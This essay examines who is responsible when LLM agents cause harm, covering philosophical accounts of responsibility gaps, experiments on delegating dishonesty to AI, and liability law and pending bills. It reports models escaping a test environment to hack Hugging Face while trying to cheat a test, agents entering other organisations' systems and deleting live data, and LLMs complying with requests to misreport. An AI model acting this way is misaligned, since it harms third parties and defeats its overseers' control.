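*Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the supposed responsibility gap for AI is always one of two older problems. If responsibility belongs to individuals, the difficulty is the problem of many hands. If a group can be responsible as a group, the difficulty is explaining how. This argument suits LLM agents, which nearly always have several organisations behind them. It works less well for a programmer who trains a small model alone, builds an agent from it and uses it at home, because only one person is involved and the agent could still do something that person had no way of foreseeing.

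### Four gaps instead of one

So far the argument has been about blame, which Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call culpability. They think AI can also create gaps in three other kinds of responsibility.

The *culpability gap* is the one Matthias described. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can count on an excuse have less reason to prevent harm. Victims may also go without compensation, and the public may look for a scapegoat.

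A *moral accountability gap* arises when people can no longer explain their own conduct to one another. A doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis may be unable to tell the patient why she reached it. An LLM agent could give her a fluent explanation to pass on, but if that explanation were false, the gap would remain and be harder to notice.

The *public accountability gap* concerns officials, who owe explanations to a public forum in Bovens's sense. When caseworkers decided benefit claims, claimants could question them. An automated system moves many of the real choices to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, which describes contractors on American welfare systems who could not or would not disclose why their software had failed.

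The *active responsibility gap* is about preventing harm. Some people do not see that they have a duty. A manager at a technology company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that their effects on privacy are not her concern. Others know their duty but cannot carry it out, like soldiers who understand the laws of war but have had too little training on a new weapon, or cannot resist pressure to misuse it. "Gap" is a loose word for the manager's case, because she has neglected a duty and may well be to blame.

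The division is useful because a remedy for one gap can leave the others open. A company might compensate everyone whose data its agent leaked, but its staff might still be unable to explain the leak and no more motivated to prevent another. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use the term "solutionism" for the belief that a technical fix, such as more explainable AI, or a new liability law will solve the whole problem. They propose instead to design the whole system, including the people in it, for "meaningful human control", meaning it should respond to the relevant human reasons and suit those people's abilities. They only outline this approach and leave the details to later work.

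### Blaming the decision to delegate

One reply to Matthias is that the people who deployed the system are responsible for the harm, even if they could not have predicted the particular event, because they knew the system was unpredictable and could have chosen not to use it. Vallor and Vierkant (2024), in *Find the Gap*, attribute this reply to Johannes Himmelreich and Deborah Johnson, among others.

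The Cambridge chapter develops the reply with two comparisons. In the first, an army officer gives a weapon to a child soldier, who kills civilians. The officer did not control what the child did, but most people would hold the officer responsible. In the second, a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He had no control over the car during the seizure, but he knew the risk and chose to drive. A commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is in a similar position, knowing that it might kill a civilian but not when or where.

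These cases refute the simplest version of the gap argument, which treats a lack of control at the moment of harm as an excuse. Many of the accidents that agents are likely to cause are of this kind. After the database deletions of spring 2026, a company that lets an agent delete its live data can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen the result.

But the driver is to blame because driving was a bad choice. If this had been his first seizure, hardly anyone would blame him for the same collision. Suppose a company tests an agent carefully, finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the clerks who used to do the work, and limits what it can access. The agent then makes a mistake that a clerk would not have made. This company is more like the driver having his first seizure. According to the chapter, people who take a risk accept responsibility for it, but everyone who drives takes some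 risk of hitting a cyclist. The chapter concludes only that a lack of control need not create a gap, and it allows that there may be one when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

A similar problem arises when nobody understands how a system works. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* borrows the philosopher Holly Smith's term "benighting act", meaning an act by which a person culpably worsens their own knowledge. A hospital might commit such an act by adopting an opaque diagnostic system, because its doctors would no longer know the basis for a diagnosis. But if the hospital refuses the system, its doctors keep the errors and biases that the system might have corrected. The paper concludes that doctors will be culpably ignorant of something whatever they choose. That is hard to accept, because a person who had no better option normally has an excuse.

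Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that there is no responsibility gap, even when the company was careful. In their view, a harm caused by an autonomous machine may simply be blameless, in which case no responsibility is missing. If it is not blameless, the blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers, regulators or others who shaped the machine. They think the real question is whether the machine was built to keep its risks morally acceptable.

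This is the most convincing denial of the gap, but it depends on knowing how much risk is acceptable. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise that difficulty against Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who compared AI with bridges in 2016. People accept that bridges occasionally collapse without anyone being culpable, if the builders took all reasonable precautions. But the standards of care for AI, unlike engineering standards for bridges, are still disputed. Until they are settled, a deployer and a victim can reasonably disagree about whether a harm was an accident.

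### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers think that Matthias and Sparrow worry too much. According to Vallor and Vierkant, Daniel Tigard points out that people already hold one another accountable for unpredictable creatures that cannot be responsible themselves, such as dogs that bite. Responsibility includes many practices besides blame, such as demanding that someone do better in future. Tigard is right that victims can ask for more than someone to blame. But someone could accept all of this and still find that nobody was to blame for the dog's first bite. The gap that Matthias described would remain, although it would matter less.

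Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, calls his view "more optimistic". According to Champagne, in *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”*, Königs accepts that autonomous robots create gaps but denies that this has to be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense, like talk of calamities that bother nobody. The objection is mainly about the word "gap", so Königs could avoid it by saying that nobody is to blame for some harms, and then asking what anyone has lost.

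The Cambridge chapter considers two things that might be lost if nobody is punished, prevention and respect for the victim. If a recruitment system rejects every woman who applies, a programmer can repair it and prevent the fault from recurring without anyone being punished. Punishment also expresses respect for the victim, but the chapter argues that there are other ways to express it, such as a soldier's funeral.

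These replies assume that other people will do the right thing without the threat of blame. The programmer has to notice the fault and get time to repair it, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worried that a company with a ready excuse would be slower to pay for that time. A funeral also does little for a family who want to know whether the death was avoidable.

*What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the confusion as a sign that the concept is defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, "epistemic responsibility gaps" and "control misalignments". This distinction helps someone investigating an agent, because not knowing who was responsible calls for evidence, while a system that left the wrong people in control needs to be changed.

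### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Goetze accepts that there may be nobody to blame but argues that some people should take responsibility anyway. Suppose an angry child pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only told the child off, as a stranger might, they would seem not to understand what being a parent involves.

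Goetze explains such cases by "moral entanglement", which arises when it is unclear where one person's agency ends and another's begins. Parents, for example, have shaped what their child does, although the child acts independently. Developers have similarly shaped an AI system by choosing its training data and goals and judging when its training was complete. When the system does harm, they should do much of what a guilty person would have to do, such as apologising, explaining what happened, offering compensation and changing the system. Goetze prefers this approach to professional codes or strict legal liability because it draws on duties that people already recognise instead of imposing new ones from above.

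The parents in the example are easy to identify, but an LLM agent has many people in their position, from the developer's staff to the user, and Goetze's account seems to entangle all of them. He ranks entanglements by how important the connection is to a person's identity, so parents owe more for their children than citizens do for their state. In a software company, this would have the odd result that an engineer whose work is central to her identity owes the victims more than a colleague who did the same job but cared less about it.

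Goetze's better reason for singling out computing professionals is that they are in the best position to anticipate and correct harm. But this has little to do with identity, and it is often a reason to single out someone else. An engineer can apologize, but usually only the company can pay compensation or withdraw the product.

Kiener (2022) asks whether people can bridge a responsibility gap at will by taking responsibility for what an AI system has done. Vallor and Vierkant reply that this idea does not fully explain why it matters who takes responsibility. A chief executive might accept responsibility for an agent he had never heard of, and the people it harmed could reasonably question whether that had changed anything.

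### Answering to the people who were harmed

Vallor and Vierkant argue that a lack of knowledge and control does not set AI apart, because people often do not know why they acted either. Psychologists have found that hunger, fatigue and unnoticed prejudice affect decisions, and that people sincerely offer false reasons afterwards. Vallor and Vierkant acknowledge that some of these findings are disputed, but they think enough of them hold up to challenge the traditional account of responsibility. If responsibility required full self-knowledge and control, hardly anyone would be responsible for anything.

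They favour a theory in which holding people responsible is a way of making them better at acting responsibly. They argue that being responsible is more like being good at mountain biking than like being lactose intolerant, because it is a skill people have to keep up. Other people's reactions help maintain it. A person who has done harm faces anger and may feel shame, which makes them more careful. This works only if the person is vulnerable to those reactions.

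In their main example, a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis that leaves a patient permanently disabled. She may never know why she made the mistake, but she and the patient know that she has to answer for it. Her reputation and confidence are at stake, and the patient's distress may lead her to check similar cases with a colleague. In a second version, the patient uploads test results and an autonomous system makes the same mistake. A medical professional on a large team checks samples of the system's output, but nobody on the team has met the patient. It is unclear which of them, if any, should answer for the mistake.

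Vallor and Vierkant call this a "vulnerability gap". To show that opacity is not the cause, they imagine a third version in which one doctor invented, built and deployed the system alone. She understands its mistake no better than the team did, but she clearly has to answer to the patient.

The person who answers for an agent's decision also needs some power to fix problems. Vallor and Vierkant describe an airline clerk facing a stranded passenger when automated systems control the passenger's flight and luggage. The clerk is vulnerable to the passenger's anger but did not cause the problem and cannot solve it, so the anger is unfair and does no good. A company that made one employee the nominal supervisor of its agents could put that employee in the same position. It is therefore worth checking whether the people an agent affects can reach someone who was involved in the decision and can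 change something.

Vulnerability seems to explain why blame changes behaviour better than it explains who deserves blame. A rich surgeon close to retirement who does not care what anyone thinks has just as much to answer for as an anxious young one. Vallor and Vierkant say that large corporations already have a vulnerability gap, and that automation widens it by splitting actions that used to belong to one person into pieces that belong to nobody. They admit that they do not yet have a full solution.

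### Whether people behave worse when they delegate

Danaher has since argued that some responsibility gaps are welcome. His 2022 paper *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* concerns choices in which every option wrongs somebody. If two patients need the last ventilator, for example, whoever decides between them may feel guilty for years, and leaving the choice to a machine could spare that person the guilt. But the relief goes to the person who would have decided, and the family of the patient who dies may still want someone to answer to them. People might also use a machine to avoid feeling guilty about a choice that is not tragic but simply wrong.

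*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, reports 13 experiments on whether people are more dishonest when they delegate to AI. Most of the experiments used a simple game in which a participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports each result, earning one cent for a reported 1 and so on up to six cents for a 6. Participants can therefore earn more by lying, up to a maximum of 60 cents. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a simple computer program to do it for them.

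| How the participant reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Told the program what to report for each possible roll | about 75% |
| Chose one of three sets of examples to train the program | about 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

A second study let 801 people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty rates were much the same. Köbis and colleagues conclude that people cheat more when they can get a machine to cheat for them without explicitly telling it to.

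Many participants used the dial to cheat, though the figure for honesty needs some care. The dial had seven positions and only full accuracy counted as honest, so if people had turned it at random, about 14% would have counted as honest. But random turning would also have put only one in six of the dishonest participants at full profit. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of them chose that setting. The main results also held when the researchers measured the reported rolls instead of sorting people into categories.

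LLM agents take instructions in ordinary language, which leaves less room for this kind of evasion. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human agent and for a machine. By their own description, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, roughly as many as when people had to specify a rule for every roll. The researchers found no reliable sign that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. In a fourth study, participants played a game in which they could hide income from a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked for slightly more cheating from machines, wanting them to declare 82.9% of the income on average, compared with 85.0% for human agents.

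The human and AI agents differed far more. The human agents could earn a bonus for following instructions, but they carried out only 42% of the requests for full cheating in the die game and 26% in the tax game. GPT-4 carried out 93% and 61%. Three other models, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also complied with most such requests. The most effective safeguard was a flat ban on misreporting, added at the end of the user's instructions. Vaguer reminders about honesty had little effect on three of the four models in the die game. These models are several generations old, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often a current agent would comply.

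None of this demonstrates a responsibility gap. Someone who turns the dial to full profit could have chosen accuracy and can largely foresee the result, so they meet both conditions for blame. The experiments also did not include a harm that nobody had asked for, which is the case Matthias had in mind. They are better evidence for Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's active responsibility gap, because people took less care to act well when they could use the machine without explicitly asking it to be dishonest. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding controls that make it easier to claim ignorance of what a machine will do.

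The difference in obedience also affects blame. A clerk whose manager tells him to falsify a tax return may refuse, and if he agrees, he shares the guilt. An agent that does as it is told takes no share of the blame, so more of it falls on the manager.

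## Who is legally liable

A court can order a company to pay for a harm without finding anybody morally to blame, so judges can decide cases while philosophers still disagree about responsibility gaps. They need a legal rule that covers the case and someone who can prove what the rule requires. Legislators and judges developed most of these rules for people and ordinary products. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, reports that few precedents settle who pays when an agent goes rogue, or how careful its developer has to be. Liability is easiest to prove when an agent has told a customer something false, and hardest in criminal law, where a prosecutor usually has to show what a person intended.

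### Statements and contracts

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's promise is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a passenger could buy a full-price ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund, and the tribunal ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages.

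To succeed in a claim for negligent misrepresentation, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed its customer a duty of care, that the chatbot's statement was misleading, and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. Moffatt also had to have reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. The chatbot's autonomy did not make any of this harder to prove. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and saw no reason why a customer should trust one part of the site less than another.

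The tribunal summarized the airline's position as being that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, quotes the summary as the airline's own words. The decision does not bind other courts, but it gives companies little encouragement to repeat the argument.

Schneier also describes a German ruling of June 2026 that held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defences that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. It called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". Schneier calculates that an error rate of 10% on five trillion searches a year would mean 16,000 wrong summaries a second. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary,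 but even a small fraction of it would expose Google to many claims if the ruling stands.

In both cases the company had published the words under its own name. Schneier wants the law to go further and treat every AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it, so that the deployer answers for it as a company answers for its human writers and negotiators. Otherwise, he argues, companies could escape liability by replacing their staff with software.

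Clifford Chance's *Who's Responsible for Agentic AI?* identifies an obstacle to treating deployers like employers. An employer is vicariously liable, meaning liable for someone else's wrong, only if an employee has committed one. Software cannot commit a legal wrong, so its deployer has nothing to be vicariously liable for. This did not matter in Moffatt's case because the airline itself had been careless. It matters when a deployer took reasonable care and the agent did something for which a human employee would have been liable.

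Contracts raise fewer problems of this kind. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, has long allowed software to form a contract even if no person reviewed its actions. A customer whose agent buys a plane ticket therefore cannot cancel the purchase just because the agent acted alone. The law is less clear if the agent misunderstood an ambiguous request or went beyond what the customer allowed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a law firm, lists both among the questions left open by S. 5051, a Senate bill on consumer agents. The bill would promote standards for recording what a customer authorised and for withdrawing that consent. Such a record would help show that an agent exceeded its instructions, but it would not settle who pays when the instructions were unclear.

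### Negligence

An agent can also do harm without telling anyone anything false, for example by deleting files. The injured person can then sue for negligence. They have to prove that the defendant owed them a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person in its position would have, and thereby caused a foreseeable harm of a kind the law compensates. In a civil court, they only have to show that each of these is more likely than not.

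An agent's autonomy makes most of this harder to prove, starting with the standard of care. Courts can judge a driver by traffic rules and a century of earlier cases, but they have no comparable guide to how many tests a developer should run or which permissions a deployer should withhold. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland that nobody has settled whether developers have a legal duty to keep their models from contributing to harm, or whether users are partly responsible because they give the instructions.

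A defendant can also argue that nobody could have predicted what the agent did, but this defense is limited because courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact sequence of events.

Causation may be the harder problem. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a New York City chatbot that told business owners they could legally take a share of their workers' tips. Nobody at City Hall had written that advice. A café owner who followed it and had to repay the staff could still argue that the city was careless to launch the chatbot without better testing. Even that argument could be difficult to make about a larger system. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center points out that an agent may divide a task among thousands of subagents, so that no human can easily reconstruct the chain of decisions. The injured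 person also usually has none of the logs.

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. Rutherford (2026), in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice*, lists it among the laws that companies running agents should worry about. The claimant still has to prove carelessness and causation, and the defendant can still dispute foreseeability or blame another company. Defence lawyers will probably argue instead that nobody could have foreseen what the AI did, and courts will have to decide how different that is from the barred argument.

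A claim can also fail because of the type of loss. American and English courts are reluctant to award damages in negligence for purely financial loss, meaning loss that does not follow from an injury or damage to property. Much of the harm that office agents cause is purely financial.

### Product liability

In a product liability claim, the claimant has to prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. Under strict liability, the claimant does not have to prove that the maker was careless.

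An exploding kettle is plainly defective, but a single bad decision does little to prove that an agent is, because even the best agent anyone knows how to build may make one in a thousand tasks. In design defect claims, American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm. The claimant might therefore have to show that different training, or a different harness, would have prevented the decision without making the agent much less useful. American courts have also disagreed about whether software is a product.

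The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would set out when AI developers and deployers are liable. The Senate Judiciary Committee's one-page summary, *AI LEAD Act*, lists claims against developers for defective design, failure to warn, broken warranties and unreasonably dangerous products. Deployers would be liable if they substantially modified a system or deliberately misused it. According to Leake & Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, a deployer who had paid a victim could recover the developer's share. Developers could not unreasonably limit their liability by contract. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes the bill as making developers liable for a "failure to exercise reasonable care". Where that test applied, the claimant would have to prove something very like negligence.

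The European Union has gone further with its revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI, and does not require proof of fault. It also has two rules that help people who cannot see inside the product:

- **Disclosure.** Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate.
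- **Presumed defect.** The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. It can also presume a defect, a causal link or both when technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that they are likely.

The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions. Clifford Chance thinks the directive falls short when an agent that is not defective does harm on its own. This gap may be smaller than it sounds because, according to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable. A larger limitation is that only individuals can claim. They can claim for lost or corrupted data unless they used it for professional purposes.

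The European Commission planned a second law, the AI Liability Directive, for claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts presume parts of the claimant's case, including against deployers who had not made the system. Industry groups said it would overburden developers, and the Commission withdrew it in 2025. Someone harmed by a deployer's carelessness in the EU therefore depends on ordinary national law.

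### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had loosened their usual safeguards and confined them to a test environment almost entirely cut off from the internet. The models got out and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) reports that Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July and described about 17,000 actions taken with little or no human direction. OpenAI confirmed days later that its models were responsible. Farrar reports that they were trying to cheat on the test.

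After the news, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests. It found that its models had entered the systems of three other organisations because a misconfiguration had left some test environments connected to the internet. Two of the three had not noticed the intrusions. As far as the companies' accounts show, nobody had asked the models to attack any of these organisations.

### Consumer protection

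The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC must show that a company was likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something important. To prove unfairness, it must show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits did not outweigh. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended harm, so an agent's autonomy is less of an obstacle to liability here. But victims cannot sue under Section 5 themselves, and the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation.

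FTC chair Andrew Ferguson holds that a company is responsible for its agents as it would be for any other tool. When someone tells a tool to do something and it does, he said at an event on 25 September 2026, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" (Zweifel-Keegan, *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*). He also criticised language that treats agents as people, because he thinks companies use it to avoid liability.

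He used to be known for a narrower view of developers' liability. In 2024 he dissented when the Commission penalised Rytr, whose AI writing tool could generate fake reviews, and in 2025 the Commission cancelled the order. The two positions are compatible because Rytr had supplied a tool that other people might misuse, while OpenAI was running its own models when they attacked Hugging Face.

Ferguson's comparison with tools works best when an agent does what someone told it to do, which OpenAI's models did not. The Commission could still argue that running such a test without better containment was unfair, but it would need to show an injury to consumers, and the direct victim was a company. If the attack had exposed the personal data of Hugging Face's users, that would be a more natural basis for a case.

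Ferguson also said that "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan concludes that companies now face a de facto federal standard and need unalterable logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they gave and what limits applied. That is a lot to infer from a non-binding remark at a public event, but keeping such logs is still sensible, since a company without them would struggle to show an investigator that it had been careful.

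Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) confirmed on 30 September that the Commission was investigating the industry. The Commission planned to demand information from OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a research group that evaluates AI models. Curi's *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (2026) reported on 15 October that OpenAI and Anthropic had received subpoenas. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to Stanciuc's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (2026). A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not an accusation, so Ferguson had not yet tested his view in court at that stage.

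### Criminal law and the problem of intent

The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) points out that a person who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems would commit a crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American hacking law. The prosecutor would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the person accessed a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and in the Hugging Face case it is hard to find anyone who did.

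The models gained access, but the law does not treat them as persons who can form an intent or stand trial. OpenAI's staff can do both, but they apparently meant the models to stay inside the test environment. The company is a legal person, but Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* explains that a corporation's criminal liability depends on the wrongful intent of particular employees.

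The law professor Gabriel Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). This is persuasive for crimes that require intent, but it would be too strong as a claim about all liability, because Hugging Face could still sue OpenAI for negligence.

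Cohen and colleagues, lawyers at Ballard Spahr, are less pessimistic about the CFAA. One of its offences covers a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage". They argue that a company could be reckless if it disabled a capable model's safeguards while leaving it some connection to the outside world. They cite the 1991 appeal of Robert Morris, whose self-copying program spread across university, government and military computers and did more damage than he intended. They also cite a 2021 case in which Porsche allegedly damaged a customer's car with a remote software update.

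Neither case solves the problem, because a prosecutor who needs to show only recklessness about the damage must still prove that the access was intentional. Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send its update to the cars, so both intended the access even though the damage surprised them. OpenAI's staff apparently intended neither the access nor the damage. They would be easier to convict if they had seen their models inside another company's systems and left them running.

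An executive order of 2 June 2026 directs the Attorney General to prioritise hacking cases that involve AI, but it cannot change what prosecutors have to prove. Victims can also sue under the CFAA, but only for losses from a violation of the Act, so they face the same difficulty proving intent.

Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, addressed a Senate subcommittee on liability for rogue AI agents on 30 September. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that he thought the Federal Trade Commission's powers and state tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, could hold AI companies accountable. He praised the common law as flexible enough for new situations, but said hacking laws could fall short because their intent requirement was written for human offenders. According to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI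 risks, accountability*, Ohm suggested letting consumers sue developers and deployers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act when an agent commits a cyberattack. He also recommended strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for serious injuries and deaths linked to such attacks.

Ohm and Ferguson agree that existing civil law applies to companies that run agents, but they disagree about whether it is enough. Ferguson wants to enforce current laws first and consider new ones only if those fail, while Ohm thinks the Hugging Face incident has already exposed gaps in them.

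### New laws and bills

| Measure | Who could be liable | What decides it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 316, California | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system | Existing law, without the defence that the AI acted autonomously | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act, US Senate | Developers, and some deployers | Product liability rules | Introduced in September 2025 |
| AI Agent Accountability Act, Hawley and Murphy | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Reckless deployment, or a lack of reasonable safeguards | Announced on 1 October 2026 |
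| CLAIM Act, Trahan | Developers | Harm, even if the developer took reasonable care | Draft released in October 2026 |
| Revised Product Liability Directive, EU | Makers of products, including software | A defect, which courts can sometimes presume | Applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| AI Liability Directive, EU | Developers and deployers | Fault, with some presumptions for the claimant | Withdrawn in 2025 |

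Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy would address the intent problem by amending the CFAA. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to use reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*). OpenAI was testing its models for this ability, so it could hardly deny knowing about the risk. The dispute would be about whether the test environment was a reasonable safeguard, which a court can judge without knowing what anyone intended.

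Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. A test based on what a developer "should have known" could therefore lead to punishing people for carelessness, which is harder to defend than making their company pay. It is slightly unclear whether the senators have introduced the bill. They "announced" it, according to Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, but Graham (2026) writes in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

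Under Representative Lori Trahan's draft, a developer could be liable even after taking reasonable care, so the inquiry into safeguards would be unnecessary. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, says the draft would make it easier for third parties to sue. Hugging Face is such a third party because it had not agreed to take part in OpenAI's test.

Some legislators want to reduce developers' liability instead. A bill before the U.S. Congress would give developers conditional immunity from civil claims over errors in AI products that professionals use to serve clients. To qualify, a developer would have to publish documentation about the model's training, performance and limitations. The lawyer or doctor using the product would then be responsible for checking its output. That arrangement is reasonable when they have time to check, but less so when an agent acts before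 they can.

### The case for and against strict liability

Strict liability would help victims most when everyone took reasonable care, because they could recover damages even if nobody was to blame. It would also spare them from having to prove carelessness with evidence that the developer holds. The Trump administration opposes new AI rules, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", which, taken literally, means strict liability.

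The economist Steven Shavell gave the classic argument about incentives in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Suppose a developer's agent causes an average of $5 million in harm a year, and a $1 million safety measure would reduce this to $3 million. Under a negligence rule, the developer adopts the measure to avoid being found careless and owes nothing for the remaining harm. Under strict liability, it adopts the measure because this saves it $2 million in damages, but it also pays for the remaining $3 million. If the agent earns only $2 million a year after the cost of the measure, strict liability gives the developer a reason to withdraw the agent or make it safer. Under a negligence rule, the developer can keep that profit while other people bear the $3 million in harm.

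Opponents worry that strict liability could drive useful agents off the market. If customers in the same example gained another $4 million that the developer could not charge for, the agent would do more good than harm, but the developer might still withdraw it because of the liability. *Reason* warned that Hawley's earlier bills would set back American AI and the economy. Ferguson similarly said in the Rytr case that penalising a developer for other people's misuse of a general tool could discourage innovation.

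Strict liability for developers could also make deployers careless. A deployer that expects the developer to pay for everything the agent deletes has less reason to restrict the agent's permissions, even though it may be much better placed than the developer to prevent the harm. Courts can limit this problem by reducing damages when the claimant was also at fault, but they would then have to compare how careless each party was, making the rule somewhat less simple.

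A liable developer may also be unable to pay. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil argues for strict liability for advanced AI. Because nobody can collect damages after a sufficiently large catastrophe, Weil proposes extra damages in smaller cases that could easily have been much worse. Clifford Chance suggests compulsory insurance or a shared compensation fund for the deployers of high-risk systems, similar to no-fault accident schemes in New Zealand and some Nordic countries. Insurers would reward safety by charging more for riskier systems. To do this, they would need good data on how often agents cause losses, which is hard to get for products that change every few months.

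Several proposals apply strict liability only to the worst harms. In a statement published on Senator Chuck Schumer's website, Arnold recommends it for attacks on critical infrastructure and for harms from biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. He compares this with existing strict liability for releasing hazardous chemicals.

Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, draw on medieval English animal law instead. Farrar explains that they sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether anyone can be held accountable for them. They compare a city's chatbot to a Pomeranian, whose owner answers for minor harm, and a system that prioritises emergency patients to a pit bull, which needs closer regulation. They compare a dangerous system that nobody controls to a wolf. Strict liability can make a pit bull's owner more careful, but it doesn't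 work for a wolf because there is no one to sue.

The common law's traditional rule for dog bites offers a compromise. Owners became strictly liable once they knew that their dog was dangerous. Under a similar rule for agents, a developer that knew its product tended to delete data, for example, would be liable without further proof of fault. Victims of a first, unforeseen kind of harm, where the responsibility gap is most plausible, would still have to prove negligence.

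### Two rules applied to PocketOS

The PocketOS deletion shows that an enacted law may do little to help a business. If PocketOS sued Anthropic and Cursor's maker for negligence under California law, AB 316 would prevent both companies from arguing that the agent had deleted the database autonomously. If the car rental firms sued PocketOS, PocketOS could not use that argument either, so the agent's confession would not excuse it. Railway, which did not develop, modify or use the agent, could still blame a "rogue customer AI", as its spokesperson did, because it would be saying that other parties were at fault.

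PocketOS would still have to prove its case. It might argue against Cursor's maker that a reasonable company would have made the agent stop before a destructive command, but it would need to show how it had configured the product's approvals. The defendants would reply that PocketOS had left a powerful token within the agent's reach and had no recent backup. California courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of fault, so if PocketOS had lost $100,000 and a court found it 40% responsible, it could recover $60,000.

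The negligence claim might fail early because PocketOS mostly lost money and working time, which a court could treat as purely financial loss. PocketOS could argue that its data counted as property, or sue for breach of contract. The contract claim would depend on the terms PocketOS had accepted, and software suppliers commonly use those terms to limit their liability.

PocketOS would have no claim under the EU's revised directive even if the deletion had happened in Europe. Any one of three facts would be enough to rule one out: the agent was on the market before 9 December 2026, PocketOS is a company, and the data was for professional use.

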